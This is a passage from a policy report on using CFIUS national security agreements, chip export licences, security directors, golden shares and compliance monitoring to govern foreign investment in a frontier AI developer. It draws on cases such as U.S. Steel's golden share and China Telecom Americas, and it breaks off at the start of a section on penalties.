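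Core42 has argued that the UAE's new export status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The official reasons for the change were mostly about the wider alliance, including the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE also made commitments to protect sensitive US technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The change is therefore weak evidence that the assurance agreement worked. Microsoft has kept expanding in the region, and in September 2026 it announced a technology framework with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar (Combs, 2026, *Microsoft announces technology framework with UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia*).

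The G42 deal shows that a foreign AI company will accept security duties to get American technology. It is little help to an agency drafting the enforcement terms of a CFIUS agreement, because under such an agreement the government could impose penalties itself, without waiting for one company to act against the other.

### Site security through chip licences

The Commerce Department can impose security duties on a data centre even when there is no foreign investment to review, by making those duties a condition of chip sales to the data centre. The clearest model is a 2024 programme that lets approved foreign data centres receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

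Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), applicants submit their customer list, their cybersecurity and staff-vetting plans, and the computing power each use requires. The data centre's home government must also give assurances about safe and secure use. An approval can require the data centre to keep out people working for countries of concern, limit the computing power it sells them and admit US inspectors. Approved sites report to Commerce twice a year. A copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, checked in June 2026, still required applicants to agree to on-site reviews.

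The AI Diffusion Rule, now rescinded, would have set baseline security obligations for approved data centres from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Without that rule's controls on weights, a chip licence can protect the data centre where a model runs but not the model.

Commerce's November 2026 rule concerns who uses a site. Commerce had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could use, in a third country, chips that it could not legally import, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

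The threshold, which applies to one data centre or a linked group, is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres and chip exporters must also investigate who owns their customers. A site that already served such customers when the rule took effect has 90 days to get a licence, and a site that starts serving them later needs a licence when it starts. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications case by case, which should leave it room to attach security conditions.

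Licences are the better tool when the site is abroad and its operator needs American chips. CFIUS generally has no power over a Malaysian data centre owned by Malaysians, but the November rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent there unless the recipient's parent company is American. Licences also provide leverage for longer, because an operator that wants newer chips has to apply to Commerce again, whereas CFIUS usually negotiates once.

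A chip licence adds nothing when a developer runs its models in the United States on chips bought there. Export controls may also not cover the fund's early access. Wiley notes that Commerce has historically not treated a foreigner's use of software on an American server as an export if the foreigner cannot download the software. Unless Commerce issues a special order like the one it sent Anthropic, the fund could probably use an unreleased model this way without a licence. A CFIUS agreement could limit that use directly.

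A deal may need both export licence conditions and CFIUS conditions. If a Qatari fund wanted to run the developer's unreleased models in its own data centre in Qatar, Commerce could make inspections and staff vetting a condition of the chip licence. CFIUS could bar the developer from sending weights to the site until the site passed an inspection. CFIUS should avoid repeating the licence conditions, because it is meant to act only on risks that other laws don't adequately address.

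According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed Commerce to issue it. Because the Treasury also chairs CFIUS, coordination should be easier than it was. Commerce is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the threshold and the rules on linked sites could still change.

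## Placing directors, observers and vetoes inside an AI company

Testing and security clauses work only if someone inside the company notices when staff ignore them. CFIUS therefore often requires a company to give a government-approved person a post or a board seat. At U.S. Steel the government went further and took a veto over some business decisions.

In the example deal, an agency could probably justify a security officer, and perhaps a director who could pause the fund's early access. A veto over public releases would probably still fail the legal test.

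### From security officer to golden share

This table lists the instruments from lightest to heaviest. Agreements vary, so the entries describe typical terms. Every instrument except the golden share is among the measures CFIUS listed for 2025.

| Instrument | Who appoints | What the person sees | What the person can stop | Duties owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security officer | The company, with the monitoring agency's approval | Access logs, visitor requests, daily practice | Single visits or access requests | To the company as an employee, plus a duty to report breaches to the government |
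| Board observer | The company, with the agency's approval | Board papers and discussions | Nothing directly | Mainly those in the agreement, since an observer is not a director |
| Security director | Shareholders, who elect a candidate the agency has approved | Everything the board sees, plus compliance records | Little alone, unless the agreement adds a veto on security matters | To the company and its shareholders, plus a duty to report to the government |
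| Security committee | The board, from approved directors | Compliance reports and security policies | Decisions the agreement reserves for it | The same as a security director |
| Proxy board or voting trust | The foreign owner, with the government's approval | The whole business | Nearly anything the foreign owner wants | To the company and its owner, and to the government on security |
| Golden share | The government, which holds the share | Whatever its terms provide | The decisions it lists | Few, since a shareholder may usually use a veto in its own interest |

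The board observer in the table reports to the government, whereas the fund's observer in the example deal reports to the fund.

A security director owes loyalty to both the company and the monitoring agency. These loyalties usually align, because a breach can cost the company a large fine. They conflict when the director suspects a breach and the other directors would rather investigate privately before reporting it. The agreement should settle this in advance, for instance by requiring a report to the agency within two days of any reasonable suspicion.

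A security officer has less standing than a director but sees more of what happens each day. Companies have a reason to take the post seriously because, under the penalty guidelines in the U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*, the committee considers whether the officer had enough authority, access and independence.

### Where proxy boards come from

Proxy boards come from the Defense Department's rules for contractors that handle classified information (32 CFR part 117). A foreign-owned contractor can lose its security clearance unless it limits the owner's influence, and the required limits depend on how much power the owner has.

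If a foreign shareholder cannot appoint a director, a board resolution that keeps the shareholder away from classified work may be enough. If the shareholder has a board seat but does not control the company, the company normally needs a security control agreement, which adds at least one outside director approved by the government. If the shareholder controls the company, the outside directors must outnumber the shareholder's representatives.

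Proxy agreements and voting trusts are for the most sensitive cases. Both put at least three US citizens in charge of the business, all with security clearances and no earlier ties to the contractor or its owner. In a voting trust they hold the shares themselves, while in a proxy agreement the owner keeps the shares and hands over the votes. The owner still collects the profits and keeps a say in a few large decisions, such as selling the company or filing for bankruptcy.

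The fund in the example deal would be near the bottom of this scale. It has 5% of the votes and an observer who cannot vote, so a proxy board would have almost no power to take away from it. Under the logic of the defence rules, the proportionate remedy is to limit what the observer and the fund's staff can see, with a security officer to enforce the limits. An agency that also wanted a security director would have to justify it by the fund's early access to unreleased models, which an ordinary 5% shareholder doesn't get.

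### The U.S. Steel agreement

In December 2023, Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel. President Biden prohibited the purchase on January 3, 2025. President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the deal on June 13, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. The purchase closed five days later for about $14.2 billion.

The companies published only a summary of the agreement. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) lists its main terms. Nippon Steel promised about $11 billion of new investment by 2028. U.S. Steel must keep its headquarters in Pittsburgh and enough American capacity to meet demand, and its chief executive and other key managers must be US citizens. Nippon Steel may not interfere if U.S. Steel seeks trade measures against foreign competitors.

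U.S. Steel's board has up to nine members, most of them US citizens, according to a stock exchange disclosure by Nippon Steel (2025). Nippon Steel picks up to eight, including two independent Americans whom CFIUS must approve. The US government picks the ninth under its golden share. A Government Security Committee of three independent directors supervises compliance and reports to both the board and the government.

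The golden share is a single preferred share that pays no dividend and that the government cannot transfer. It lets the government block:

- cuts to the promised investment
- a change of name, or a move of the headquarters or legal home
- transfers of production or jobs out of the United States
- major purchases of competing US businesses
- some decisions on closing or idling plants, trade, labour and foreign sourcing

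The share is unusual in who holds these powers. While Trump is president, the company needs written consent from him or his designee, according to the company's charter (S&P Global, 2025). At other times, the Treasury and Commerce Departments decide together as monitoring agencies. In a November 2025 letter, Trump (2025) designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the vetoes, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. Both serve only while they remain federal employees, so Shapiro is not independent of the government, though he may be independent of Nippon Steel.

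U.S. Steel's charter also has a stronger legal effect than an ordinary agreement. Any listed step the company takes without consent is void from the start, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. An agency enforcing an ordinary agreement usually has to prove a breach and then seek a penalty.

Former officials disagree about how new this is. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's foreign investment work, told S&P Global that he knew of no earlier case of a company issuing stock to the government. But he thought the share's purpose was close to what CFIUS often does, since the committee has long approved directors and required companies to keep operations in the country. Stephen Heifetz, a former CFIUS official, called the President's direct role unique but noted that the agencies answer to the President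 anyway.

Some terms are far from the usual concerns of investment review. S&P Global described a steel price floor that bars the company's six-month average spot price from falling below 85% of a market index. Plotinsky also knew of no earlier agreement that required capital spending.

### Granite City

Within three months of receiving its golden share, the government threatened to use it. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel told about 800 workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that the plant would stop processing steel in November. The company said it would keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called the chief executive, Dave Burritt, and said Trump would use his veto, according to sources cited by Fortune (2025).

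U.S. Steel reversed its decision on September 19. Three days later the White House said it had blocked the shutdown "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to the Associated Press's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). The company would not discuss that account and said only that it had found a way to keep the plant supplied.

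The White House says it threatened a veto, and there is no public sign that it formally used one. The charter protects the plant from closure, idling or sale until June 18, 2027, except for temporary idling. The company's other plants have protection until June 2035. U.S. Steel maintained that it was complying fully with the agreement, but it gave way before any court had to decide whether its plan was a breach, so the scope of the veto was not tested.

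U. S. Steel (2026) announced in March that it had restarted one of two blast furnaces at its Granite City plant and hired about 400 people. The company credited customer demand, so the restart is weak evidence of the veto's effect.

In 2026 the golden share also became an issue in U.S. Steel's wage talks with the United Steelworkers. A law professor quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) said the veto over moving jobs abroad gave the union some protection it would normally have to bargain for. He also called the share a "wild card", because a president who is not committed to unions may use it differently. The share does not stop the company from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, which was one of the union's main fears about the purchase.

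The United Steelworkers and US Steel reached a tentative contract in November. It covers more than 10,000 workers and includes $4.5 billion of investment at union sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). It is unclear how much the golden share contributed, because the union had made investment guarantees a priority anyway.

### The company whose owners removed its directors

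A 2024 penalty shows how easily a seat without this kind of protection can fail. According to its enforcement page, CFIUS settled a case against an unnamed company for $8.5 million after the company's majority shareholders organised the removal of all its independent directors. The removals left the security director's post vacant and ended the board's security committee. CFIUS found that the company had broken its agreement by failing to ensure that anyone could do the oversight work.

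The settlement also closed an investigation into whether the company had broken the agreement by transferring intellectual property to third parties. The obvious danger of leaving the seats empty is that such a transfer could take place, but CFIUS does not say whether one did during that time.

Under ordinary company law, majority shareholders can usually replace directors whenever they like, so a single vote can remove a security director whom the monitoring agency has approved. In this case the penalty fell on the company, although its shareholders had planned the removal.

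In the example deal, the fund could not remove the security director with its 5% stake, but the developer's founders or other large investors might try to if they found the director a nuisance. CFIUS can set conditions only for parties to the transaction, and those shareholders may not be parties.

U.S. Steel's charter deals with this by giving the right to remove the government's director to the government alone. A developer could create a similar share with no power except to elect and remove the security director. A simpler safeguard would be to link the seat to the fund's access:

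> The fund may not use any unreleased model while the security director's seat is vacant. The developer will propose a replacement to the monitoring agency within 14 days.

This binds only the developer and the fund, and it takes effect without a court or a penalty. It also gives the fund, which has paid for early access, a reason to press for a quick replacement.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Press reports at the time said that DeepMind's founders had insisted on an ethics board as part of the deal, but no government signed that promise.

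Google never published the board's members, its powers or any decision it made. Later press accounts describe a single meeting, held at SpaceX in 2015. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that an agreement from the time of the sale would give an ethics board control of any DeepMind-built artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks). DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more legal independence, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group in 2023.

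The reported agreement may have been legally binding, but almost nobody could have enforced it. Only the parties could have sued, and the founders, who cared most about the promise, now worked for Google. Users and outside researchers had no rights under it, and because they had never seen the terms, they could not tell whether Google had broken it.

CFIUS could not have helped, since an American company was buying a British one. If a government had signed a similar agreement, it could have asked for the board members' names and the dates of their meetings, and imposed a penalty if there were none. The agreement would also have had to specify how often the board must meet, what it must see and what it may stop, because a promise to "establish an ethics board" would be as hard to enforce as a promise of "industry standard" security.

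### Whether a security director could judge a release

Suppose the developer in the example plans to give the fund a new model on March 1. CAISI's tests put the model just below the agreed threshold for cyberattacks. One of the developer's engineers believes a software tool due in April would push it over the threshold. A security director with a background in classified contracting would know to ask whether anyone had tested the model with the tool, but might not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

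Security directors are better placed to judge whether the company followed its procedures than to judge the danger itself. They can check that CAISI had its full 30 days, that the version going to the fund is the one CAISI tested, and that nobody pressed the engineer to stay quiet. To judge the danger, a director would need a technical adviser, paid by the developer but chosen by the director.

A director may not hear about a pending release, because executives often decide on releases between board meetings. The agreement should therefore give the director the test results and any internal objections at least ten days before each handover.

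The pool of candidates for security director is small because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or own shares in one. CFIUS already requires some companies to prevent or disclose conflicts of interest among security directors. In an AI deal, that rule should cover shares in rival developers, because a director who owned them could profit from a delay.

The director's powers should also match the risk the deal creates. A right to pause a handover to the fund for 15 days, while the monitoring agency decides what to do, would clearly meet that standard. The director could speak and vote on a public release like any other board member, but a special power to block it would face the same legal objection as a government veto.

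### Fitting the seat around existing safety bodies

Some developers already have bodies meant to slow a dangerous release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to halt one. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments about that committee. This is a precedent for a US government body making safety governance a condition of approving a corporate change. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors.

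Adding a board seat could unintentionally end a trust's power to elect a majority of directors. If the trust elects three of five directors and CFIUS adds a sixth, the trust elects only half the board. The parties could avoid this by giving an existing seat to the security director or by using an observer instead.

The agreement should also specify what happens when the safety committee and the security director disagree. If the committee approves a model but the director has doubts, the director's pause on the fund's access should stand. If the committee objects and the director does not, the company's own rules should still apply, so that executives cannot treat the director's silence as government approval.

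Existing bodies have more technical knowledge than a single director, but their members' positions may be less secure. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Under pressure from staff and investors, the company reinstated him within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. A security director could face the same pressure, but the monitoring agency could penalise the developer for forcing the director out.

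### The dispute over a government veto

The main argument for a veto is speed. At Granite City, the government learned of a decision, objected and got it reversed within about two weeks, without a lawsuit or a fine. Canada, by contrast, had to go to court after U.S. Steel cut production it had promised to maintain there. Speed would matter more for AI than for steel, because a company can restart an idle plant but cannot recall model weights once a foreign government has copied them. The government may also have intelligence about the fund that it cannot share with the developer's board, and a veto would let it act on this before any harm occurred.

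Opponents can cite the same plant as a case where the veto looked more like a tool of employment policy. U.S. Steel planned to shift processing to Pennsylvania and Indiana and had promised no layoffs, so the threat to national security was hard to see. A government with similar power over a frontier developer could use it to protect jobs in a particular state, or withhold consent to a merger until the company changed its rules on military use. Because threatening a veto can be enough, the public might never learn what the government had asked for.

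The Commerce Department already tests AI models through CAISI and licenses exports of advanced chips. If it also held a developer's golden share, as it in practice holds U.S. Steel's, the company would find it hard to refuse any request from the department, however weak the legal basis.

The effect on investors is uncertain. An analyst quoted by the Herald-Star (2025) warned that foreign buyers may stay away if they risk having the government as a partner. An expert quoted by PBS saw no such deterrent effect and expected golden shares only in sensitive and complex cases. Dechert thinks new governance conditions could appear in high-profile deals. A large foreign investment in a frontier developer would probably be such a deal.

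A veto guards against the investor only if the investor could influence the decision. The U.S. Steel vetoes limit a foreign owner, but a veto over the example developer's general business would limit only its American managers. A few decisions do concern the fund, such as giving it earlier access, sending weights to a data centre it owns, or letting it buy more shares. CFIUS already requires approval for some increases in a foreign investor's stake or rights. A veto limited to these decisions would be much easier to defend, and an ordinary contract could provide it without a golden share.

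If the government insisted on a share anyway, the developer should ask for limits in the charter. Consent could be automatic unless the government refused within ten days and gave written reasons connected to the fund. The charter could also bar anyone with ties to a rival developer from exercising the veto. U.S. Steel obtained a comparable protection against Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace its management. The company's charter bars people connected with Ancora from acting as Trump's designee.

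The developer should also ask for an end date for the veto. Nippon Steel wanted the golden share's powers to lapse after three or four years, but officials insisted on making them permanent, according to The Daily Upside. The developer would have a better argument, because the veto could end with the fund's early access, like the sample testing clause. It could also walk away more easily than Nippon Steel, which had spent 18 months trying to complete its purchase.

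## Monitoring compliance after the deal closes

The sample clauses for the example deal would require the developer to send notices, keep logs, admit testers and fill a board seat, possibly for years. Government officials would have to check that it complied. They usually do most of their work on an agreement in its first months, and after that they rely heavily on the company's own reports.

### The monitoring cycle

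Monitoring often begins with a kick-off meeting, where officials from the monitoring agencies and the company agree on what the terms mean. In the example deal, they might decide whether a model with a new safety filter counts as a new version. The law also requires a compliance plan for each agreement, specifying which agency is responsible, how and how often it will check compliance, and whether an outside firm will help. According to CFIUS, every active agreement that took effect in 2025 has one.

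The company then nominates a security officer, whom officials interview and may reject. One agreement that GAO examined allowed 14 days for this and required the officer to be a US resident with no second nationality who could qualify for a Secret clearance. At a frontier developer, that rule could exclude some of the engineers who know the systems best. The company also drafts policies for the agencies to approve, such as one on what its staff may tell the investor.

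Defense Department officials told GAO that agencies often have a fixed period to review a company's proposals and may lose the chance to reject them if they miss the deadline. The 30-day limit on objecting to a replacement security control in the example deal would have the same effect, so an overworked official could weaken the agreement by falling behind.

Once the policies are in place, the company trains its staff, sends periodic reports and answers the agencies' questions. It must also report actual or suspected breaches. Colin Costello, a lawyer who represented the intelligence agencies at CFIUS until 2020, told the legal news service MLex (2026) that companies themselves report most known violations. This may be because companies are honest or because agencies rarely find the breaches companies don't report, and the public figures don't show which.

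Site visits are the main independent check. Officials agree on an agenda with the company, inspect records and systems, test locks and logins, and interview managers and ordinary staff. They often bring specialists from their own departments, such as Navy engineers, Army chemists or Energy Department physicists. After one visit, officials told a company to update a policy and the related training. Agreeing on the agenda in advance makes a visit more efficient, but it also gives the company time to fix or hide problems before officials arrive.

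Some agreements add audits, in which an outside firm checks whether the company complied over a past period. When officials confirm a breach, they usually start with a remediation plan, such as extra training or new internal controls, and decide separately whether to seek a penalty.

The cycle ends when the agencies terminate the agreement, perhaps because the investor has sold its stake or the company has stopped making the sensitive product. The agencies can also amend an agreement. The Department of Homeland Security amended one that had an end date so that it could renew the measures for risks it was still concerned about. This is a useful precedent for renewing a time-limited testing duty in the example deal, though the risk would remain only if the fund had kept some access.

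### What GAO found

GAO studied the five agencies that managed the most agreements: the Treasury and the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice. Its auditors analysed Treasury data for 2000 to 2022, read the agencies' internal guidance and interviewed officials. They also read 19 agreements to see how monitoring works in practice. The sample was not representative, so the proportions below may not hold for the other agreements.

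| Provision | Agreements containing it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Compliance staff who meet set criteria | 17 |
| Government access and inspection | 16 |
| Specific policies or procedures | 11 |
| An outside auditor or monitor | 8 |

The Commerce Department, which has the most relevant AI testers, was not among the five, so it probably has less experience monitoring agreements than they do.

The agencies had more work than they could comfortably manage. The number of active agreements roughly quadrupled in the ten years to 2022. The Defense Department wanted each officer to handle no more than 15 agreements, but each had about 27. Treasury officials thought visits should generally happen at least once a year, but for many agreements they managed only about one every three years. The Energy Department sometimes declined to lead on agreements in its own field because it lacked the staff, and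 left them to an agency that had more people.

Agreements have also become harder to monitor. To check a promise to keep supplying the government, an official may only need to confirm that the company still makes the product. Data security agreements contain more technical restrictions and take more work to check. The agreements for the example deal would be of this kind. Defense officials cautioned that a more complex agreement is not necessarily more effective or easier to enforce.

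GAO found that the agencies had no shared, written process for reviewing old agreements. Officials were unsure what evidence would justify ending an agreement, and requests to end one typically took many months. The agencies also handled compliance plans differently. The Energy Department wrote a detailed plan for each agreement, Homeland Security relied on the agreement itself and its general guidance, and Justice officials thought the Treasury kept the plans for all the agencies.

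The agencies also could not easily count violations, because they kept records differently and a single incident reported by a company could turn out to be several violations or none. Treasury officials said most violations were minor or technical, such as a missed reporting deadline. That may be right, but it is hard to check without a consistent count.

GAO made five recommendations, all to the Treasury, which agreed with them. GAO has since recorded this progress:

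| Recommendation | Status at GAO's last detailed update |
|---|---|
| Write down how the committee decides on enforcement | Open in April 2025, with procedures in draft |
| Write down how it reviews old agreements | Done by February 2025, with a review of agreements every two years |
| State what the Treasury's extra monitoring staff are for | Done by July 2024, with a target caseload for each person |
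| Analyse whether the new staffing level is sufficient | Open in April 2025 |
| Coordinate staffing across agencies regularly | Done by June 2025, with meetings twice a year |

GAO may have closed the enforcement recommendation since then, as it had priority status. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June letter to the Treasury Secretary, reports that the department had carried out four priority recommendations since August 2025, but does not list them.

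For an AI agreement, the two-year review is the most important of these changes because it gives the agencies a regular chance to update outdated terms. The agencies agreed to it mainly to find agreements to end, however. Two years is a long time in AI development, so the monitoring agency in the example deal should keep to the yearly review in the sample testing clause.

### How often officials visit

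The agencies made 79 site visits in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The number of agreements and conditions in force fell only slightly over the same period, from 242 to 234, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If officials spread their visits evenly, each company would get one about every three years at the 2024 rate and nearly every six at the 2025 rate.

Those averages are a poor guide to any particular agreement. Treasury officials told GAO that a complex agreement, or one with possible compliance problems, may need several visits a year, while a simple one may need none. The total also includes temporary arrangements for deals that CFIUS never cleared, which generally need less monitoring. An agreement with a frontier developer would presumably need more visits than most. But even two visits a year to one developer would equal 5% of all the visits made in 2025.

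MLex presents 2024 as an exception, when the Biden administration pushed visits to an unusual level, and suggests they have now returned to normal. Visits averaged 47 a year over five years, but only 39 if 2024 is excluded, which is almost exactly the figure for 2025. In September 2023 Paul Rosen, the Treasury official then in charge of investment security, told companies to expect more checks and visits. Staffing for the Treasury's whole CFIUS programme rose from the equivalent of 88 full-time employees in the 2023 financial year to 122 in the next.

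Pillsbury puts more weight on capacity, because CFIUS reported serious staff shortages during the 2025 funding lapses. This is probably only part of the explanation. Even if officials had made no visits during the roughly 120 days when the lapses paused review deadlines, they would have made about 53 in the rest of the year at the 2024 pace.

Neither explanation is very reassuring for AI safety. If 40 visits a year is normal, that is well below what Treasury and Defense officials told GAO they wanted. If the lapses caused the drop, another lapse could interrupt monitoring just as a developer was preparing to hand over a new model.

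The agencies can also reduce their monitoring work by ending old agreements. They terminated eight in 2021, 25 in 2024 and 23 in 2025. The total was 246 at the end of 2023, according to the trade newsletter WTTL, and has since fallen. Costello calls some of the remaining ones "zombie" agreements, because the risk has faded or another law now covers it. Ending more of these could free officials for harder cases, but at the current rate it will help only a little.

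### China Telecom Americas

US telecoms regulation offers a detailed public record of what can happen when officials rarely check compliance. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses carriers, and for years it took security advice from "Team Telecom", an informal group of officials from the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense. The group also monitored compliance with the security promises that foreign-owned carriers made to get or keep their licences. These promises work in much the same way as CFIUS agreements.

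China Telecom Americas, the US subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, gave such promises in July 2007. It undertook, among other things, to take "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorised access to its US records. The FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021) describes what followed:

- **May 2007.** Before signing, the company told officials that it would inform them before storing any US business records abroad.
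- **May 2013.** The company introduced a new system, and its affiliates outside the United States could now get at US records.
- **January 2016.** The company told officials that it had stored records abroad temporarily during the change of systems, and had kept them in California since June 2014.
- **April 2019.** After officials asked more questions, the company admitted that its foreign affiliates had had access from May 2013.

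Officials took almost six years to get a full admission from the company, whose 2016 report had pointed them away from the problem. The company argued that its 2007 letter did not require it to give notice before making records available abroad, that officials had raised no questions in 2016, and that storing records is different from giving access to them. The FCC rejected these arguments and found that the company had not been truthful.

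A 2020 Senate subcommittee investigation found that officials had visited the company only twice since the 2007 letter. It concluded that the FCC and Team Telecom had failed to monitor three carriers owned by the Chinese government (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2021). By then the White House had replaced Team Telecom with a formal committee.

In October 2021 the FCC voted to end China Telecom Americas' authority to operate as a carrier and gave it 60 days to stop. The FCC found that the company had wilfully broken two of the five provisions in its 2007 letter, and that further promises would not solve the problem. The decision also rested on the Chinese government's control of the company and on a changed security environment, so the case doesn't show that the FCC would have revoked the authority for the breaches alone.

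Even after the FCC revoked its authorization, China Telecom said it would continue some services that it considered outside the order, according to Reuters' *China Telecom plans to continue some U.S. services after FCC revokes authorization* (2021). Eight days later, the chairwoman of the FCC (2021) wrote to the company's lawyer to remind the company of the order.

The company made its promise about foreign storage in answer to a question and later argued that the 2007 letter did not contain that promise. An agency drafting an AI agreement should therefore put any promise it relies on in the agreement itself. The dispute over storage and access could also recur with model weights, because a developer could keep every copy in Texas and still let an engineer abroad open one remotely. The sample security clause limits where the developer keeps the weights, so it should also limit where people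 may use them from.

The comparison is limited because China Telecom Americas, like ByteDance in the TikTok talks, was itself the suspected source of the risk. The developer in the example is not, but it might still be slow to report an embarrassing mistake, especially while raising money.

### Third-party monitors

Agencies that can't make frequent site visits may require the company to hire an outside auditor or third-party monitor. Unlike an auditor, a monitor works with the company continuously and reports to the agencies. In one agreement that GAO read, the company had to replace certain software, and a monitor inspected the work on site and reported on its progress. In another, an auditor did an initial audit, and the agencies could then require one every year.

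The monitor can provide skills the government lacks and is present between official visits. In the example deal, it could run the fingerprint check on every version the fund received. It would also cost the government nothing directly, because the company signs the monitor's contract and pays its fees.

A monitoring firm paid by the company it monitors has a conflict of interest, because it may worry that reporting many problems will lead the company to replace it or give its other business to a competitor. The firm also has a reason to be strict, since it needs the agencies' approval for future appointments. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how much of its income comes from the company and how much from government-approved work. No public study appears to compare what paid monitors find with what officials find at the same companies.

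CFIUS agencies can reject a proposed firm and comment on its monitoring plan. Some conditions CFIUS adopted in 2025 require the parties to prevent or disclose conflicts of interest involving monitors and auditors. Disclosure alone is weak protection if only a few firms are qualified, because the agencies may have to accept a firm with a known conflict.

For the example deal, an agency could ask for stricter terms:

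> The monitor will send each report to the monitoring agency and the developer at the same time. The developer may not dismiss the monitor or withhold its fee without the agency's consent. The monitor may not do other work for the developer or the fund during its appointment or for two years afterwards.

The last sentence would reduce the number of eligible firms. Many security and consulting firms use or resell frontier models, so a ban on all dealings with the developer might exclude nearly all of them. The agency could allow ordinary purchases of the developer's products but ban consulting work, shared ventures and shareholdings.

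A monitor can itself become a security risk. To check access to the model weights, its staff need to know where the developer stores them and how it protects them, which is information a thief would want. The monitor should therefore be able to see access logs and fingerprints of the weights but not copy the weights, and the developer should vet the monitor's staff as it vets its own.

Officials don't agree on how much to use these firms. Treasury officials told GAO that a larger staff would let CFIUS depend less on the firms. Defense officials thought the whole committee should make that decision. With 40 visits in 2025, the committee does not seem able to give the firms up.

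### What monitoring the example deal would take

Suppose the developer makes monthly updates to the models it offers the fund. The earlier estimate of CAISI's work assumed four new versions and six substantial updates a year. The other two monthly updates would be too small to re-test, in the developer's view. The monitoring agency would still have to check all 12, because it also needs to verify the developer's judgement about which updates are small.

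The table gives a rough estimate of the agency's own work in a normal year, leaving out CAISI's tests. The numbers are assumptions, not figures from any existing agreement.

| Task | Times a year | Staff days each time | Staff days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an update before the fund gets it | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Reading quarterly reports and transfer logs | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Deciding on new sites, staff and security controls | 10 | 1 | 10 |
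| Site visits by a team of three | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Following up the yearly attempt to steal the weights | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Looking into suspected breaches | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | | | **114** |

At 220 working days a year, this is about half of one official's time. A Defense Department officer with 27 agreements can give each one about eight days a year, so the example deal would need roughly 14 times the average. Even at the department's target of 15 agreements per officer, it would need about eight times the average. Many agreements are simple, so the gap between the example deal and other demanding cases would be smaller. The first year would take longer because the agency would also have to approve the security officer, the director and all the policies.

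Half an official's time is a small cost for a $10 billion investment. The government will have more trouble finding people with the right skills than paying them. More than half of the 114 days go to checking updates, visiting sites and following up the attempted theft, and an official without technical training would struggle with all three. For example, they might have to rely on the developer to say whether an update was minor or major.

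The agencies could borrow specialists, as they already do for site visits. CAISI's staff would be the natural choice, but the tests alone would take them 180 days a year. The Energy Department draws on its national laboratories for advice on agreements, and CFIUS now has its own technical staff at the Treasury. Hiring specialists is slower, partly because of security clearances, and the government would be competing for them with the developers it was monitoring.

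A third-party monitor could take over the monthly checks and most of the log reading. That would save up to 44 of the 114 days, less the time officials spent reading the monitor's reports. Officials should still repeat a few of the checks themselves each year, without telling the monitor which ones, to get some evidence of whether it is doing its job.

Visits alone could not keep up with the models. At the 2025 average of nearly six years between visits, the developer would release about 70 monthly updates before anyone came to look, and a three-year testing duty could begin and end without a single inspection. The agreement should therefore make each handover depend on a check:

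> The fund may not use a new or updated version until the third-party monitor has confirmed in writing that the developer gave the required notice, that any required test is complete, and that the version matches the one tested.

Under this rule, a missing record would delay the fund, so both the fund and the developer would have a reason to supply it. The security exception in the sample testing clause would still apply, and the monitor would check urgent fixes afterwards. The rule would not catch a developer that secretly gave the fund a different model. That is one reason to keep the visits and to compare the fund's actual use with the approved list.

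The parties would probably ask for automatic approval if the monitor took too long. The agency could accept a short deadline for the monitor, since the company can pay for more staff. But it should refuse any deadline that would let an untested model through because officials were busy.

If the agency could not find enough staff, it could negotiate conditions that require less monitoring. Limiting the fund to four new versions a year, with no updates between them except urgent fixes, would cut the agency's routine checks from 24 days to eight and CAISI's testing from 180 days to 120. The fund would have slightly older models for part of the year but would still get new versions before the public does.

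## Penalising a breach

Suppose a third-party monitor finds that the developer in the example deal gave the fund a new model before CAISI had tested it. Officials could respond with anything from a warning letter to a process that could end with the President ordering the fund to sell its stake. The law would allow a fine of up to $10 billion for that one breach. But the largest fine CFIUS has disclosed is $60 million, and it has disclosed none for 2025.

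### Who decides on each response

| Response | Who must agree | Known use |
|---|---|---|
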